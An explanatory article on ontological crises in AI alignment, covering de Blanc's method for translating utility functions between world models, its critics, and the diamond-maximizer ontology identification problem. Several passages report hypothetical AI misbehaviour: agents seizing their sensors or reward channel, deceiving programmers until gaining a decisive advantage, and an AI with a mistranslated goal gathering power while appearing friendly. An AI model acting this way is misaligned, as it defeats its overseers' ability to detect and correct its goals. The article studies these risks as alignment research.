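# Ontological crises: what happens to an agent's goals when its model of the world changes

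## The problem and where it came from

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's model of the world changes and its goal is not well defined in the new model. The agent can be a person, a machine, or anything else that acts to bring about a goal. Most of the technical work comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where programmers have to write down a goal before they know how the finished system will represent the world. The problem is more general, though, because people also state their aims in terms of their current picture of the world, which can change.

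### The basic terms

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Suppose the agent is a heating controller, the region is a room, and the target is 20 degrees Celsius.

The controller needs a *world model*, which an agent uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. For example, the model predicts the next thermometer reading from the present reading and the action "heater on". Every world model has an *ontology*, which is the set of kinds of things, properties and states that it contains. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists, but in this literature it usually means what a single model contains. In the controller's classical ontology, the room holds atoms, each with a position and a velocity, and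 a complete state of the room is a list of all those positions and velocities.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible state or history of the world a number saying how good it is for the agent. Classical physics makes the temperature of a gas proportional to the average kinetic energy of its atoms, so the programmers can write the rule directly over the list. For a state s, the controller averages ½mv² over the atoms, converts the result to a temperature T(s), and deducts one point for each degree between that temperature and the target:

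U(s) = −|T(s) − 20|

The controller can rarely predict exactly which state will follow an action, so it calculates the action's *expected utility*. It multiplies the utility of each possible state by the probability of that state given the action, then adds the results.

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s), with the sum running over all states s

Suppose switching the heater on will leave the room at 20 degrees with probability 0.9 and at 23 degrees with probability 0.1, which gives an expected utility of −0.3. Leaving it off will mean 18 degrees for certain, which gives −2, so the controller switches the heater on.

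A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that the agent infers rather than observes directly. The controller's utility function takes the velocities of atoms as input, but the controller observes only thermometer readings. Human goals often depend on latent variables too. Someone who wants a friend to be happy can infer that happiness only from the friend's words and face.

### How a goal becomes undefined

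Now the controller learns quantum mechanics and adopts it because it predicts better. A state in the new model is a wavefunction, a mathematical object from which one can calculate the probabilities of measurement results. It generally does not assign an atom both an exact position and an exact velocity. De Blanc adds that atoms are not fundamental to a quantum worldview, and that the new ontology may contain no reference to them at all. The old rule needs a list of velocities, which the new model does not provide. U therefore has no value for any state of the new model, and the controller cannot calculate expected utility.

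After the change of physics, the controller may forecast the room better than it ever did and still have no grounds for ranking "heater on" above "heater off". This differs from having a goal that is hard to achieve. On a freezing night with a broken heater, every state the controller can reach scores badly, but each still has a score, so the controller can pick the least bad. It also differs from ordinary uncertainty. A controller with a faulty thermometer does not know which state the room is in, but it can weigh the possibilities. De Blanc concludes that the agent has to resolve the crisis before it can make any plans towards its goal.

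Quantum theory has a perfectly good notion of temperature, and a physicist could repair this particular goal by hand. But the repair requires knowledge that the utility function does not contain, and it involves a choice. The physicist could, for example, replace the classical average with the quantum expectation of kinetic energy, or drop kinetic energy and use the thermodynamic definition of temperature. The two agree closely for the air in a warm room but differ near absolute zero. Atoms in a cold solid keep some kinetic energy however cold it gets, so a rule that calculates temperature from kinetic energy gives a figure above zero where the thermodynamic definition gives zero. The difference doesn't matter for heating a living room, but with a goal more complicated than temperature, it may be much less obvious where the candidates disagree, or which of them the programmers would have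 wanted.

How a real system would respond at this point depends on how its programmers built it. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change and whose software crashes when a prankster replaces its model of household objects with particle physics. A crash is at least easy to notice, but the entry on ontological crises at LessWrong, an online forum where much of this literature first appeared, also considers systems that keep their old preferences, or that revise them in a way nobody detects until something goes wrong.

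### Two escapes and what they cost

A controller that never changed its ontology would keep its goal well defined, but de Blanc sets this option aside because an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. Heating is a good illustration, because classical physics wrongly implies that a hot body radiates unlimited energy at short wavelengths, a failure that physicists call the ultraviolet catastrophe. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), mentions the same failure as a reason why models containing only classical atoms explain even surface phenomena poorly. Programmers could instead freeze a better ontology, such as present-day physics, but they would be assuming that no later discovery will revise it. Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less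 than a century.

As a compromise, the controller could predict with quantum mechanics and score outcomes with its old classical model. But it would then need a *translation map*, usually written φ, that assigns each quantum state a classical state or a probability distribution over classical states. The compromise was supposed to avoid the problem of finding such a map.

The other option is to define the goal in terms of sensory input. The programmers could reward a thermometer reading of 20 instead of a room at 20 degrees. Whatever physics the controller's model uses, it must still predict thermometer readings, so the goal stays defined. De Blanc accepts that this sidesteps the crisis. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, works this way and always tries to maximise the values arriving on its reward channel. De Blanc adds that humans and other animals rely partly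 on a similar kind of learning.

The drawback is that the controller no longer has any reason to prefer warming the room to warming the thermometer, which a lamp next to the sensor would do. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expect agents that score extremely well on a measure defined over observations to be the kind that seize control of their observation channel. They argue that punishing such attempts would only give the agent a reason to deceive its programmers until it gained a decisive advantage. These arguments concern idealised and very capable agents. A domestic controller's goal has the same flaw, but the controller will never move its own thermometer because it lacks the means.

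Defining a goal over sensory input avoids the problem only while the sensors stay the same. De Blanc's method assumes that an agent keeps the same sensors and motors throughout, and he leaves their replacement to later researchers. If a householder swaps the thermometer for an infrared camera, the controller receives input over which it has no goal.

If both escapes are impractical, the agent needs a goal about the world that still applies when its model changes. LessWrong describes the task as creating preferences that optimise "the same external facts" while the agent modifies its representation. The temperature example suggests that the dispute will be over which facts count as the same, because two ways of repairing a goal can give the same results in every case the programmers had in mind but different results elsewhere.

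### Three versions of the problem

Writers on this subject use the same terms for three different situations, and a solution for one may not help much in the others.

An agent may replace its own model, as the heating controller does. In the simplest case, the agent has both models and a utility function that fits the old one, and lacks only the map between the two models. New physics is the most dramatic cause of such a change, but probably not the most likely. Arbital argues that an AI would run into the problem much earlier than that, when it found a more efficient way to represent something it already knew about.

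A difficulty can also arise without any change of model, when a person wants an AI to carry out a goal and the two have used different models from the start. For example, a householder may ask for a comfortable room when the controller has learned to predict readings without forming any variable that corresponds to comfort, or has formed several that partly do. The householder's concepts are in a brain and the controller's are in a learned system, and nobody has a full written description of either. However, the person can answer questions about what they meant, at least for cases they can understand, and the translation is right if the AI acts on that meaning.

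Finally, a person's own concepts may change. Nobody wrote a utility function for human beings, so no programmer's intention can settle what the old goal was about. The person who judges whether a value has survived is also the one whose concepts have changed. LessWrong gives loss of faith in God as the clear human example, but Dai doubts that it is a severe case, because removing gods from a picture of the world leaves people and ordinary objects in place.

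A procedure that compares two explicit models could solve the controller's problem. It could help the householder only after somebody had written down the householder's model, and even then a person whose concepts are changing might not accept its result.

### How the question changed

The earliest work in this line came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who started from programmers' mistakes about an AI's goals rather than from physics. He wanted an AI that could recover from those mistakes. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed "external reference semantics", under which the AI treats its stated goals as probabilistic hypotheses about something outside itself. A correction from the programmers then counts as evidence, and the AI has no motive to resist it.

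De Blanc, writing at the same institute, thanks Roko Mijic for discussions of his ideas in 2009. His May 2011 paper replaced the general worry with the mathematical question of how an agent can construct the translation map φ by comparing its old model with its new one. He called his method ad hoc and hoped that others would develop new solutions. The following year, Dai applied the question to people, asking whether there is any principled way to translate human values into the terms of physics.

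The institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released a technical agenda on 23 December 2014 with the post *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Soares and Fallenstein no longer assumed a pair of known models. They asked how to identify a goal's ontology within a given world model and which types of world model allow this, and they called it the ontology identification problem. A companion report on value learning, which MIRI announced in January 2015 in *New report*, covered how a system could learn what to value. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) then set aside the complexity of human values and asked for a program that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. By 2016 MIRI had a second agenda, from Taylor and colleagues (2016), with eight research areas about advanced machine-learning systems.

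Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2018) listed the problem among the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it models. In a 2020 essay, Stuart Armstrong asked what an agent should do when an old concept can be extended to a better model in several conflicting ways, a situation he called model splintering. In another essay that year, John Wentworth posed the pointers problem, the question of what the latent variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another model.

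The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied the question to trained systems in its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which is mainly about how to translate what an AI's model represents into the terms of a person's model. ARC called this task "closely related to ontology identification". In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when such a translation is guaranteed to exist, and proved conditions under which one agent's latent variables must be a function of another's. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium, which suggests that the heating controller's goal is one of the easier ones to carry over to a new model. But their theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the relevant observations, and the controller replaced its old physics because it made worse predictions.

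It is hard to establish how the problem ranks among others today. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* (Zarncke, August 2026) charts research programmes against a list of open problems. One entry, "Tiling", includes the question of whether a goal survives when the world model is rebuilt. Another, "Value Referents", concerns whether the people or things that values apply to remain identifiable after a change of representation. Both were among four entries that seemed to have little evidence behind them. Zarncke does not infer that researchers have neglected them, and allows that a lack of shared terminology or errors in the chart could explain the gaps. The terminology explanation has some support, since the chart puts the pointers problem under value learning, a separate entry. The chart is also one person's work, and Zarncke revised it within the month after feedback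 from readers.

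## Translating a utility function by matching two models' predictions

De Blanc constructs the translation map φ by comparing how the old and new models behave. He looks for a way to pair their states so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions, and then gives each new state the utility of the old states paired with it. The agent needs no description of what the new states mean. He imagined that programmers would write a utility function for one ontology that they understood, and that a program would translate it to many others before anyone switched the agent on. To explain the method, he uses only an old ontology O₀, in which the programmers defined the goal, and a new one, O₁, which the agent now thinks is more accurate.

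### The models and the map

De Blanc uses what he calls finite state models. At each time step the agent acts, the model enters one of a finite number of hidden states, and the agent receives an observation. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the observation depends only on the state. Both the next state and the observation can involve chance.

Such a model has a transition matrix Tˣ for each action x, where x is a label and not a power. Column j of Tˣ lists the probability of each possible next state when the present state is j. The model also has an output matrix A, whose column j lists the probability of each observation in state j. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one, as in T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ. The two models can have different numbers of states but must share the same actions and observations.

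The map φ is stochastic, which means that it turns a new state into a probability distribution over old states. If the old model has n₀ states and the new one n₁, φ is a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns. De Blanc then composes the old utility function with φ, so the utility of a new state s′ is an average over the old states s:

U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U(s)

He also needs a partner map from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

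De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. He expects a near match because both models describe the same reality and should therefore resemble each other. That is plausible for a corrected map of a building, but much less obvious for classical and quantum physics, which have very different states even though they agree about many measurements.

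### How the method scores a pair of maps

The agent can predict what action x will do in the new model in two ways. It can use T₁ˣ directly, or it can translate the present state into the old model with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix notation, the second method is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ. If the maps are good, the two methods give nearly the same answer. The same should hold in the other direction, when the agent uses the new model to predict what x will do in the old one. Computer scientists call this mutual simulation *bisimulation*.

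De Blanc measures the remaining disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution Q approximates another distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same. If the new model is certain that a step leads to a particular cell and the detour gives that cell a probability of 0.9, the divergence is about 0.11, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at zero it is infinite. For whole matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this total as small as possible:

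Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The terms in the square brackets compare transitions, and the other two compare observations. The observation terms follow de Blanc's prose, in which A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀. His printed formula instead has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹, but these matrices cannot be multiplied because their sizes do not match. In his example, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows.

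### The corridor

In that example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc thinks that the agent should still go to the right end. He allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected, and finds anything else counterintuitive. He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

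| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells map to the old end cells, and the new middle cell maps about equally to the old second and third cells. The old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1), so the translated utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the agent still heads for the right end.

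This goal is easy to carry over because the agent can see when it has reached an end. Suppose the programmers had instead wanted the agent to stand in the old third cell, with utilities (0, 0, 1, 0). The same φ turns these into (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent will go to the new fourth cell and treat the middle cell as worth about half as much. The old third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right, and no cell in the longer corridor is both. A programmer who had counted from the left would want the new third cell. The translation preserves the distance from the right end, although the original goal gave no reason to prefer it to the distance from the left.

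The figure of 0.496 also affects how the agent gambles. The agent would give up a guaranteed place in the middle cell for a 60% chance of reaching the fourth cell, even if failure left it somewhere worthless. The exact figure depends partly on which solution the search happened to find. Because the corridor is symmetrical, the mirror image of de Blanc's solution has the same score, but it would give the middle cell a utility of 0.503.

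De Blanc describes both products of the two maps as close to an identity matrix, meaning that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is a fair description of going from the old model to the new one and back, where the old second cell returns to itself with probability 0.851. In the other direction, the new middle cell returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. Some loss in this direction is unavoidable because the old model has only four states to represent the new model's five.

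The detour is even less accurate at predicting movement. A step right from the middle cell should lead to the fourth cell, but with de Blanc's numbers, the detour gives that outcome a probability of only 0.36 and gives the right end 0.496, because a four-cell corridor has no middle cell to step from. The best available match can therefore be poor, and the method includes no threshold at which the agent should stop trusting φ and ask someone.

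Readers on LessWrong questioned the approach within days, in a May 2011 discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One commenter thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical questions. Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results when the two distributions are swapped.

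The paper does not answer that second question. De Blanc compares the models in both directions, but always uses a model's own matrix as P. A detour that rules out something the model predicts therefore gets an infinite penalty, while one that allows a little of what the model excludes gets a small penalty. This helps to explain the split in the middle of the corridor. Suppose φ sent the middle cell entirely to the old second cell, and φ⁻¹ sent the old left end only to the new left end. For a step left from the middle, the detour would then predict the left end with certainty, when the correct prediction is the new second cell, and this error alone would make the whole score infinite. A different measure of disagreement might divide the middle cell differently, which would give the agent different utilities.

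### Staircases, and what the map leaves undecided

Colthurst (2013), in *Thoughts on "Ontological Crises"*, doubts that an agent needs to construct φ at all, because evidence strong enough to make a scientist change ontologies will usually suggest how the old and new ones are related. Special relativity, for instance, limited relative velocities to the speed of light and supplied the new rule for combining velocities.

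His larger objection is that composing U with φ may give the wrong utility function even when φ is right. He imagines a robot on a line with positions 0 to 9, where higher positions are better and U(x) = x. The robot then finds that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99, with each old position covering ten new ones. Under the obvious map, every position from 20 to 29 has a utility of 2, so the robot gains nothing by walking from 20 to 29 and then gains a full point with the next step. Colthurst compares this staircase to aliasing, the distortion from sampling a signal too coarsely, and thinks the robot would want something smooth such as x/10.

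A commenter replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic. If the probabilities shift gradually from one old position to the next, the average utility rises gradually too. This happens in the corridor, where an agent's utilities of (0, 1, 2, 3) become (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3), with no sudden jump.

De Blanc's scoring might rule out Colthurst's map. Suppose that one action moves the robot one position in either model, so that a step right from 25 leads to 26. The detour translates 25 to the old position 2, steps to 3, and translates back to somewhere between 30 and 39. It gives 26 no probability, so the score is infinite. But neither Colthurst nor the commenter worked out which map would win, and de Blanc left open what to do when two models have time steps of different sizes. The reply also fails if Colthurst is right that science often supplies φ ready-made, because such a map may be deterministic,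 which would bring back the staircase.

Colthurst's remedy is to treat φ as a constraint on the new utility function. The designer assigns a prior to all possible utility functions over the new states, in effect ranking them by plausibility. The robot then picks the function with the highest prior among those that give the new states corresponding to each old state x a mean utility of U(x). His own x/10 doesn't quite meet this condition, because its mean over positions 20 to 29 is 2.45 rather than 2. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing the robot's choices.

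He uses the term "meta-preferences" for the considerations behind the prior, such as smoothness, symmetry and simplicity. Smoothness favours functions that give similar utilities to states the robot can easily move between. Symmetry favours functions that stay the same however the states are rearranged, as long as the effects of the robot's actions are unchanged. Simplicity favours functions that a short, fast program can compute.

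These are reasonable defaults, but a goal can violate all of them and still be what somebody wants. A person who wants the robot on one exact square has a goal that is neither smooth nor symmetrical. Colthurst accepts that mathematics will not supply the right prior. He describes a robot that is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers another. Nothing predetermines how cautious it should be with the new resource, and he leaves that decision to the designer. That weakens the method's original appeal, which was that it would derive the new goal from the old goal and the two models alone.

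### States that behave alike but differ in value

For example, an agent has a coin in a sealed box. The agent can wait or turn the box over, and it only ever observes a closed box. It wants the coin to lie heads up, so heads has a utility of 1 and tails 0. The agent then adopts a new model that describes the coin as an arrangement of particles with two states, a and b. State a is in fact the heads-up coin. In both models, waiting changes nothing and turning the box over swaps the two states.

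If φ pairs a with heads and b with tails, every prediction matches and the score is zero, the best possible. If φ instead pairs a with tails and b with heads, with φ⁻¹ changed to match, the score is still zero, because waiting still changes nothing, turning the box still swaps the states, and the agent still observes a closed box. But the translated utilities change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so an agent that believes the coin is in state a will now turn it over.

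More computing power would not help, because both solutions already have zero error. A person would tell them apart by knowing that *a* describes a coin lying heads up, but the matrices don't contain that knowledge. De Blanc deliberately excludes it by requiring that the names of states not matter.

Exact ties like this are probably rare, because goals usually concern things that leave some trace. If the box had a small window, the observation terms would immediately distinguish heads from tails. Near ties are a more realistic worry. A contented friend and an unhappy friend who hides it well behave differently only now and then, so confusing them would worsen the score only slightly, and the method gives that error no extra weight however much the agent cares about the difference.

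*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav (2024), restates the method for Markov decision processes, models in which the agent can see which state it is in. It compares starting probabilities where de Blanc compares observations, which happens to break some of these ties. If the coin starts in state a with probability 0.9 in the new model and heads up with probability 0.9 in the old one, the exchanged pairing no longer scores zero, but if both probabilities are 0.5, the tie remains.

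Another way to separate the states would be to compare their values directly. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between a state s in one process and a state s′ in another:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ · W(P₁, P₂; d) }

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards in the two processes, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. W is the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. If the coin gives a reward of 1 whenever it is heads up and γ is 0.9, heads in one process is at distance 0 from heads in the other and at distance 10 from tails.

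De Blanc's score treats the two pairings as equal because it has no reward term. He could not simply add one, since the distance requires R₂, the reward in the new model, which an agent in an ontological crisis lacks. Someone who already had a proposed R₂ could use the distance to check it against the old goal.

### Search, cost and fixed sensors

Hill-climbing stops at a local optimum, where no small change improves the score, even if a better solution exists elsewhere. De Blanc found several local optima even for the corridor. Each is a different pair of maps and may give the agent a different goal. niplav points out that it is hard to estimate how much computation the method needs without a precise description of the search or any formal analysis of it.

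De Blanc acknowledges that the method is impractical for large ontologies. The corridor needs 40 numbers, 20 for each map. A model of a room that records a hundred yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, and no computer could store a full matrix over them. He suggests looking for ways to map between larger ontologies that have internal structure. Research on causal abstraction pursues this by relating the variables inside two models.

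The method needs fixed sensors and motors because the scoring compares the two models through their observations and actions, the only things they have in common. With a new sensor, A₀ and A₁ would list different observations, and the observation terms would be meaningless. De Blanc also leaves open how to treat models whose states vary continuously.

niplav offers a cheaper procedure for an agent that already knows how its old categories relate to its new ones. Take someone who sorts animals by where they live and prefers air animals to water animals with a strength of 2. In niplav's example, air animals turn out to be 45% birds and water animals 90% fish. Multiplying the shares by the strength gives a preference for birds over fish of 0.45 × 0.9 × 2, or 0.81. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of options.

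However, the translated preferences can contradict each other. This person also prefers land animals to air animals with a strength of 1. In the example, half of land animals are mammals, as are a tenth of air animals and a tenth of water animals. The procedure therefore produces a preference of 0.225 for mammals over birds and another of 0.09 for birds over mammals. Another algorithm has to reconcile the two, and the answer can depend on whether it runs after every change of ontology or only after the last.

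### When the translation fails

Stuart Armstrong thought de Blanc's approach was sensible, but his October 2011 post *AI ontology crises* considers how badly an AI might behave if such approaches translated its goals poorly. For example, an AI that maximises pleasure over time might learn that time is relative, and then accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

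Armstrong rated the danger highest when the new goal resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to detect. With only a little noise, some of the safety precautions written into the goal might still work. Larger errors could also be less dangerous. If the new goal were alien but achievable, the AI would still have reason to gather power and appear friendly, but the goal might be bizarre enough for people to notice. Armstrong expected an AI to become inactive if it could not influence its utilities, for instance because they varied wildly between microscopic states it could not control. An AI that could no longer understand the world at all would be harmless, but this is very unlikely, since its own observations and deductions probably led it to the new model.

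Commenters disputed the reassuring cases. One argued that an AI with very little influence over its utilities would pursue whatever slim chances it had, and might collect resources to do so. Armstrong replied that the case concerned utilities the AI could not influence at all. Another commenter warned that parts of the system could keep working after the overall goal had stopped guiding them, so a memory-management routine might end up directing the AI's behaviour.

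All of this is informal reasoning about imagined systems, without experiments. But the coin example supports Armstrong's concern about detection. In it, the translation completely reverses the goal even though the two models match perfectly, so a programmer who checked only the score would see nothing wrong.

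## Finding the object of a goal inside an unknown model

De Blanc's method begins with two models that a program can read in full, but in the diamond maximizer problem, nobody knows in advance what the agent's model will look like. Yudkowsky asks for a description of a program that, running on a computer far larger than anyone could build, would turn about as much of the universe into diamond as physics allows. The program has to find diamond in whatever model the agent comes to believe.

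### What the problem removes and what it leaves

Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has an exact chemical definition. A carbon atom, meaning one with six protons in its nucleus, counts as diamond if it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, with each atom's time measured along its own path through spacetime.

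If the definition is right, a goal this exact avoids both the complexity of human values and the danger that some unforeseen arrangement will score higher than real diamond. An early version wrongly required bonds to three other carbon atoms, until a reader named Malcolm Ocean asked whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms bonded to three others form graphite, not diamond.

Other difficulties remain even with vast computing power. An agent on a physical computer has to understand that it can damage its own hardware. It may also build other agents or meet some that can predict what it will do. Yudkowsky removes these difficulties too in an "unreflective" version, where the computer sits outside the physical world the agent acts on and no other agent matters. He thinks the main difficulty left is probably ontology identification.

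That difficulty has two parts. The programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents it. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial that accompanies the Arbital article, describes the first problem as an unknown territory and the second as an unknown map.

### An agent with nowhere to look

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how the world might respond to its actions. AIXI gives simpler hypotheses higher prior probability, updates the probabilities as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward across all the hypotheses.

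Suppose the programmers want AIXI to maximise diamond instead of reward. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program. The programmers know what its output means because the output has to match the data from AIXI's webcam, but they have no similar way to interpret its working memory. In an extreme case from Arbital, the program simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, then gives that civilisation a motive to predict the webcam data. To extract an amount of diamond from this program, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, and determine whether its members have a concept of diamond and have calculated how much there is outside their universe.

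Asking AIXI for pictures of diamonds would have the same flaw as rewarding the heating controller for a thermometer reading. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) allow a much wider choice of goals by extending AIXI from rewards to a general class of utility functions, partly because people may want to specify an AI's goal themselves. These functions assign a number to each history of actions and percepts. Such a function could in principle estimate the amount of diamond from the history, but somebody would still have to specify how, which is the original problem.

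### An agent that can count atoms

Yudkowsky next restricts the hypotheses so that the programmers can read them. He imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Every simulation marks each carbon atom with the number 6 and lists the atoms bonded to it, so a short program can count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers also supply a rule that converts simulated light falling on the webcam into predicted webcam data.

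This agent would pursue diamond in a classical universe. In ours, it eventually sees the results of quantum experiments, which no simple arrangement of classical atoms produces. The simplest classical hypothesis that fits is probably that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the world that contains this computer. It places no value on a diamond in front of the webcam, because under this hypothesis that diamond is only a pattern in the computer's memory. According to Arbital, it is not obvious how the agent would behave.

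Allowing quantum universes as hypotheses would not help if the utility function found no sixes in them and gave them all the same value, c. Let p be the probability that the universe consists of classical atoms, and D(a) the expected diamond from action a if it does:

EU(a) = p · D(a) + (1 − p) · c

When the agent compares two actions, the last term is the same for both, and multiplying by p does not change which action scores higher. The agent makes the same choices whether p is a half or one in a trillion, so a possibility it has almost ruled out determines all its choices.

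The heating controller lost its goal when it changed its model of physics. AIXI-atomic assigns a number to every action, so it keeps running and gives the programmers no sign that anything has gone wrong.

### Rebinding, and the case of carbon-14

A sensible agent that learned nuclear physics would conclude that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus and its electrons, and would keep making diamond. Yudkowsky calls the task of producing this behaviour the *utility rebinding problem*. When he wrote the Arbital article, he knew of no candidate formula for it.

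Such a formula would have to distinguish things that turn out to have parts from things that turn out not to exist. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification is several related problems, and separates changes in a model's level of detail from goals that have no object, such as finding a sister whom the person giving the order never had. Carbon belongs in the first group, but AIXI-atomic in effect puts it in the second, since it keeps looking for carbon atoms without parts in a universe that has none.

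An agent that gets this right must still decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons, which make it heavier, but it forms the same bonds. The old utility function used the term "carbon atom" before anyone knew about neutrons, so it doesn't settle the question. Yudkowsky's definition accepts any number of neutrons, but he wrote it knowing about isotopes.

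The agent would act differently depending on whether its goal counts only carbon-12 or every carbon isotope. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. If only carbon-12 counts, an atom in a diamond scores only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, with probability 0.989⁵, or about 0.946. An ordinary diamond would lose roughly 5% of its value, so the agent would have a reason to use resources to purify carbon. If every isotope counts, it has no such reason, although it might still avoid carbon-14, which slowly decays into nitrogen.

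For this reason, Arbital describes rebinding as value-laden, and compares the question of carbon-14 with the question of how much chimpanzees should matter to us. It suggests that researchers might separate a purely formal part of the problem, such as how to rebind the goal to at least carbon-12 and recognise the doubtful cases. That would be useful, since an agent that reliably made carbon-12 diamond would be far closer to what its programmers wanted than AIXI-atomic.

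### The proposed remedies

One suggestion is to let the agent choose only among hypotheses with a readable structure. AIXI-atomic did this too, but its hypotheses were too narrow to describe the real world. A *dynamic Bayesian network* is more flexible. It has a set of variables and rules for how their values at one moment affect the probabilities of their values at the next. Yudkowsky believes that such networks can represent any computer with limited memory, so the agent would lose little ability to explain what it sees. But because the networks are so flexible, the best one might represent the world by simulating some other, unreadable program. He hopes for a richer language in which the simplest good model would already contain diamond as a category, but nobody has shown that such a language exists.

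If the agent's model is readable, the utility function could search it for anything that fits a structural description. The tutorial's version looks for things that have six parts of each of three types, matching the electrons, protons and neutrons of carbon-12, and that are bonded to four others of the same kind. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed. But the programmers must know enough about the representation to guess how carbon will appear in it, and a model that tracked quarks or fields might not contain this pattern. The description also excludes carbon-13 and carbon-14, so whoever wrote it would have decided, perhaps without noticing, that diamond made of those isotopes has no value.

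The programmers could instead show the agent pictures labelled "diamond" and "not diamond" and define diamond as the cause of the first group. But a picture has many causes, including the light that reached the camera, the stone, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. Several sets of examples might narrow down which cause is meant. Photographs of one stone under different lamps would help rule out the light, and photographs of synthetic stones would help rule out geological pressure. Yudkowsky leaves open which examples would distinguish diamond from every other sparkling white thing, even for an agent that searches for whatever best fits the definition. He also notes that distant superintelligences might make themselves the most likely cause of what the agent sees.

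A realistic agent would have what Yudkowsky calls a *multi-level map*, with most things modeled at levels above atoms. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. The programmers could attach the goal to a high level, as "that hard sparkling stuff", and let the agent work out what that stuff is made of. A discovery about nuclei would then change the lower levels but not the high one. Yudkowsky knew of no formal account of how to assign probabilities over such maps, even with unlimited computing power. The agent would still need a rule for carbon-14 once it began making diamond atom by atom.

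Finally, the programmers could inspect the model and reconnect the goal by hand. Pärnpuu observed in 2016 that the problem had not yet become a practical one because manual intervention was easier than building a system that didn't need it. Inspection could work if the model changed slowly, or if routine changes left some levels of the model unchanged. It fails when revisions come faster than people can understand them. Having the agent ask its programmers when it is unsure reduces the work, but the agent then has to find them in the new model.

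### Why the problem would come before new physics

According to the Arbital tutorial, an agent's switch to more efficient representations is likely to cause trouble before any new physics does, and it could defeat even a careful programmer. In the tutorial's example, a programmer shows the agent graphite and diamond and notes which parts of its model respond, but loses track of those parts when the agent reorganises its model to save computation.

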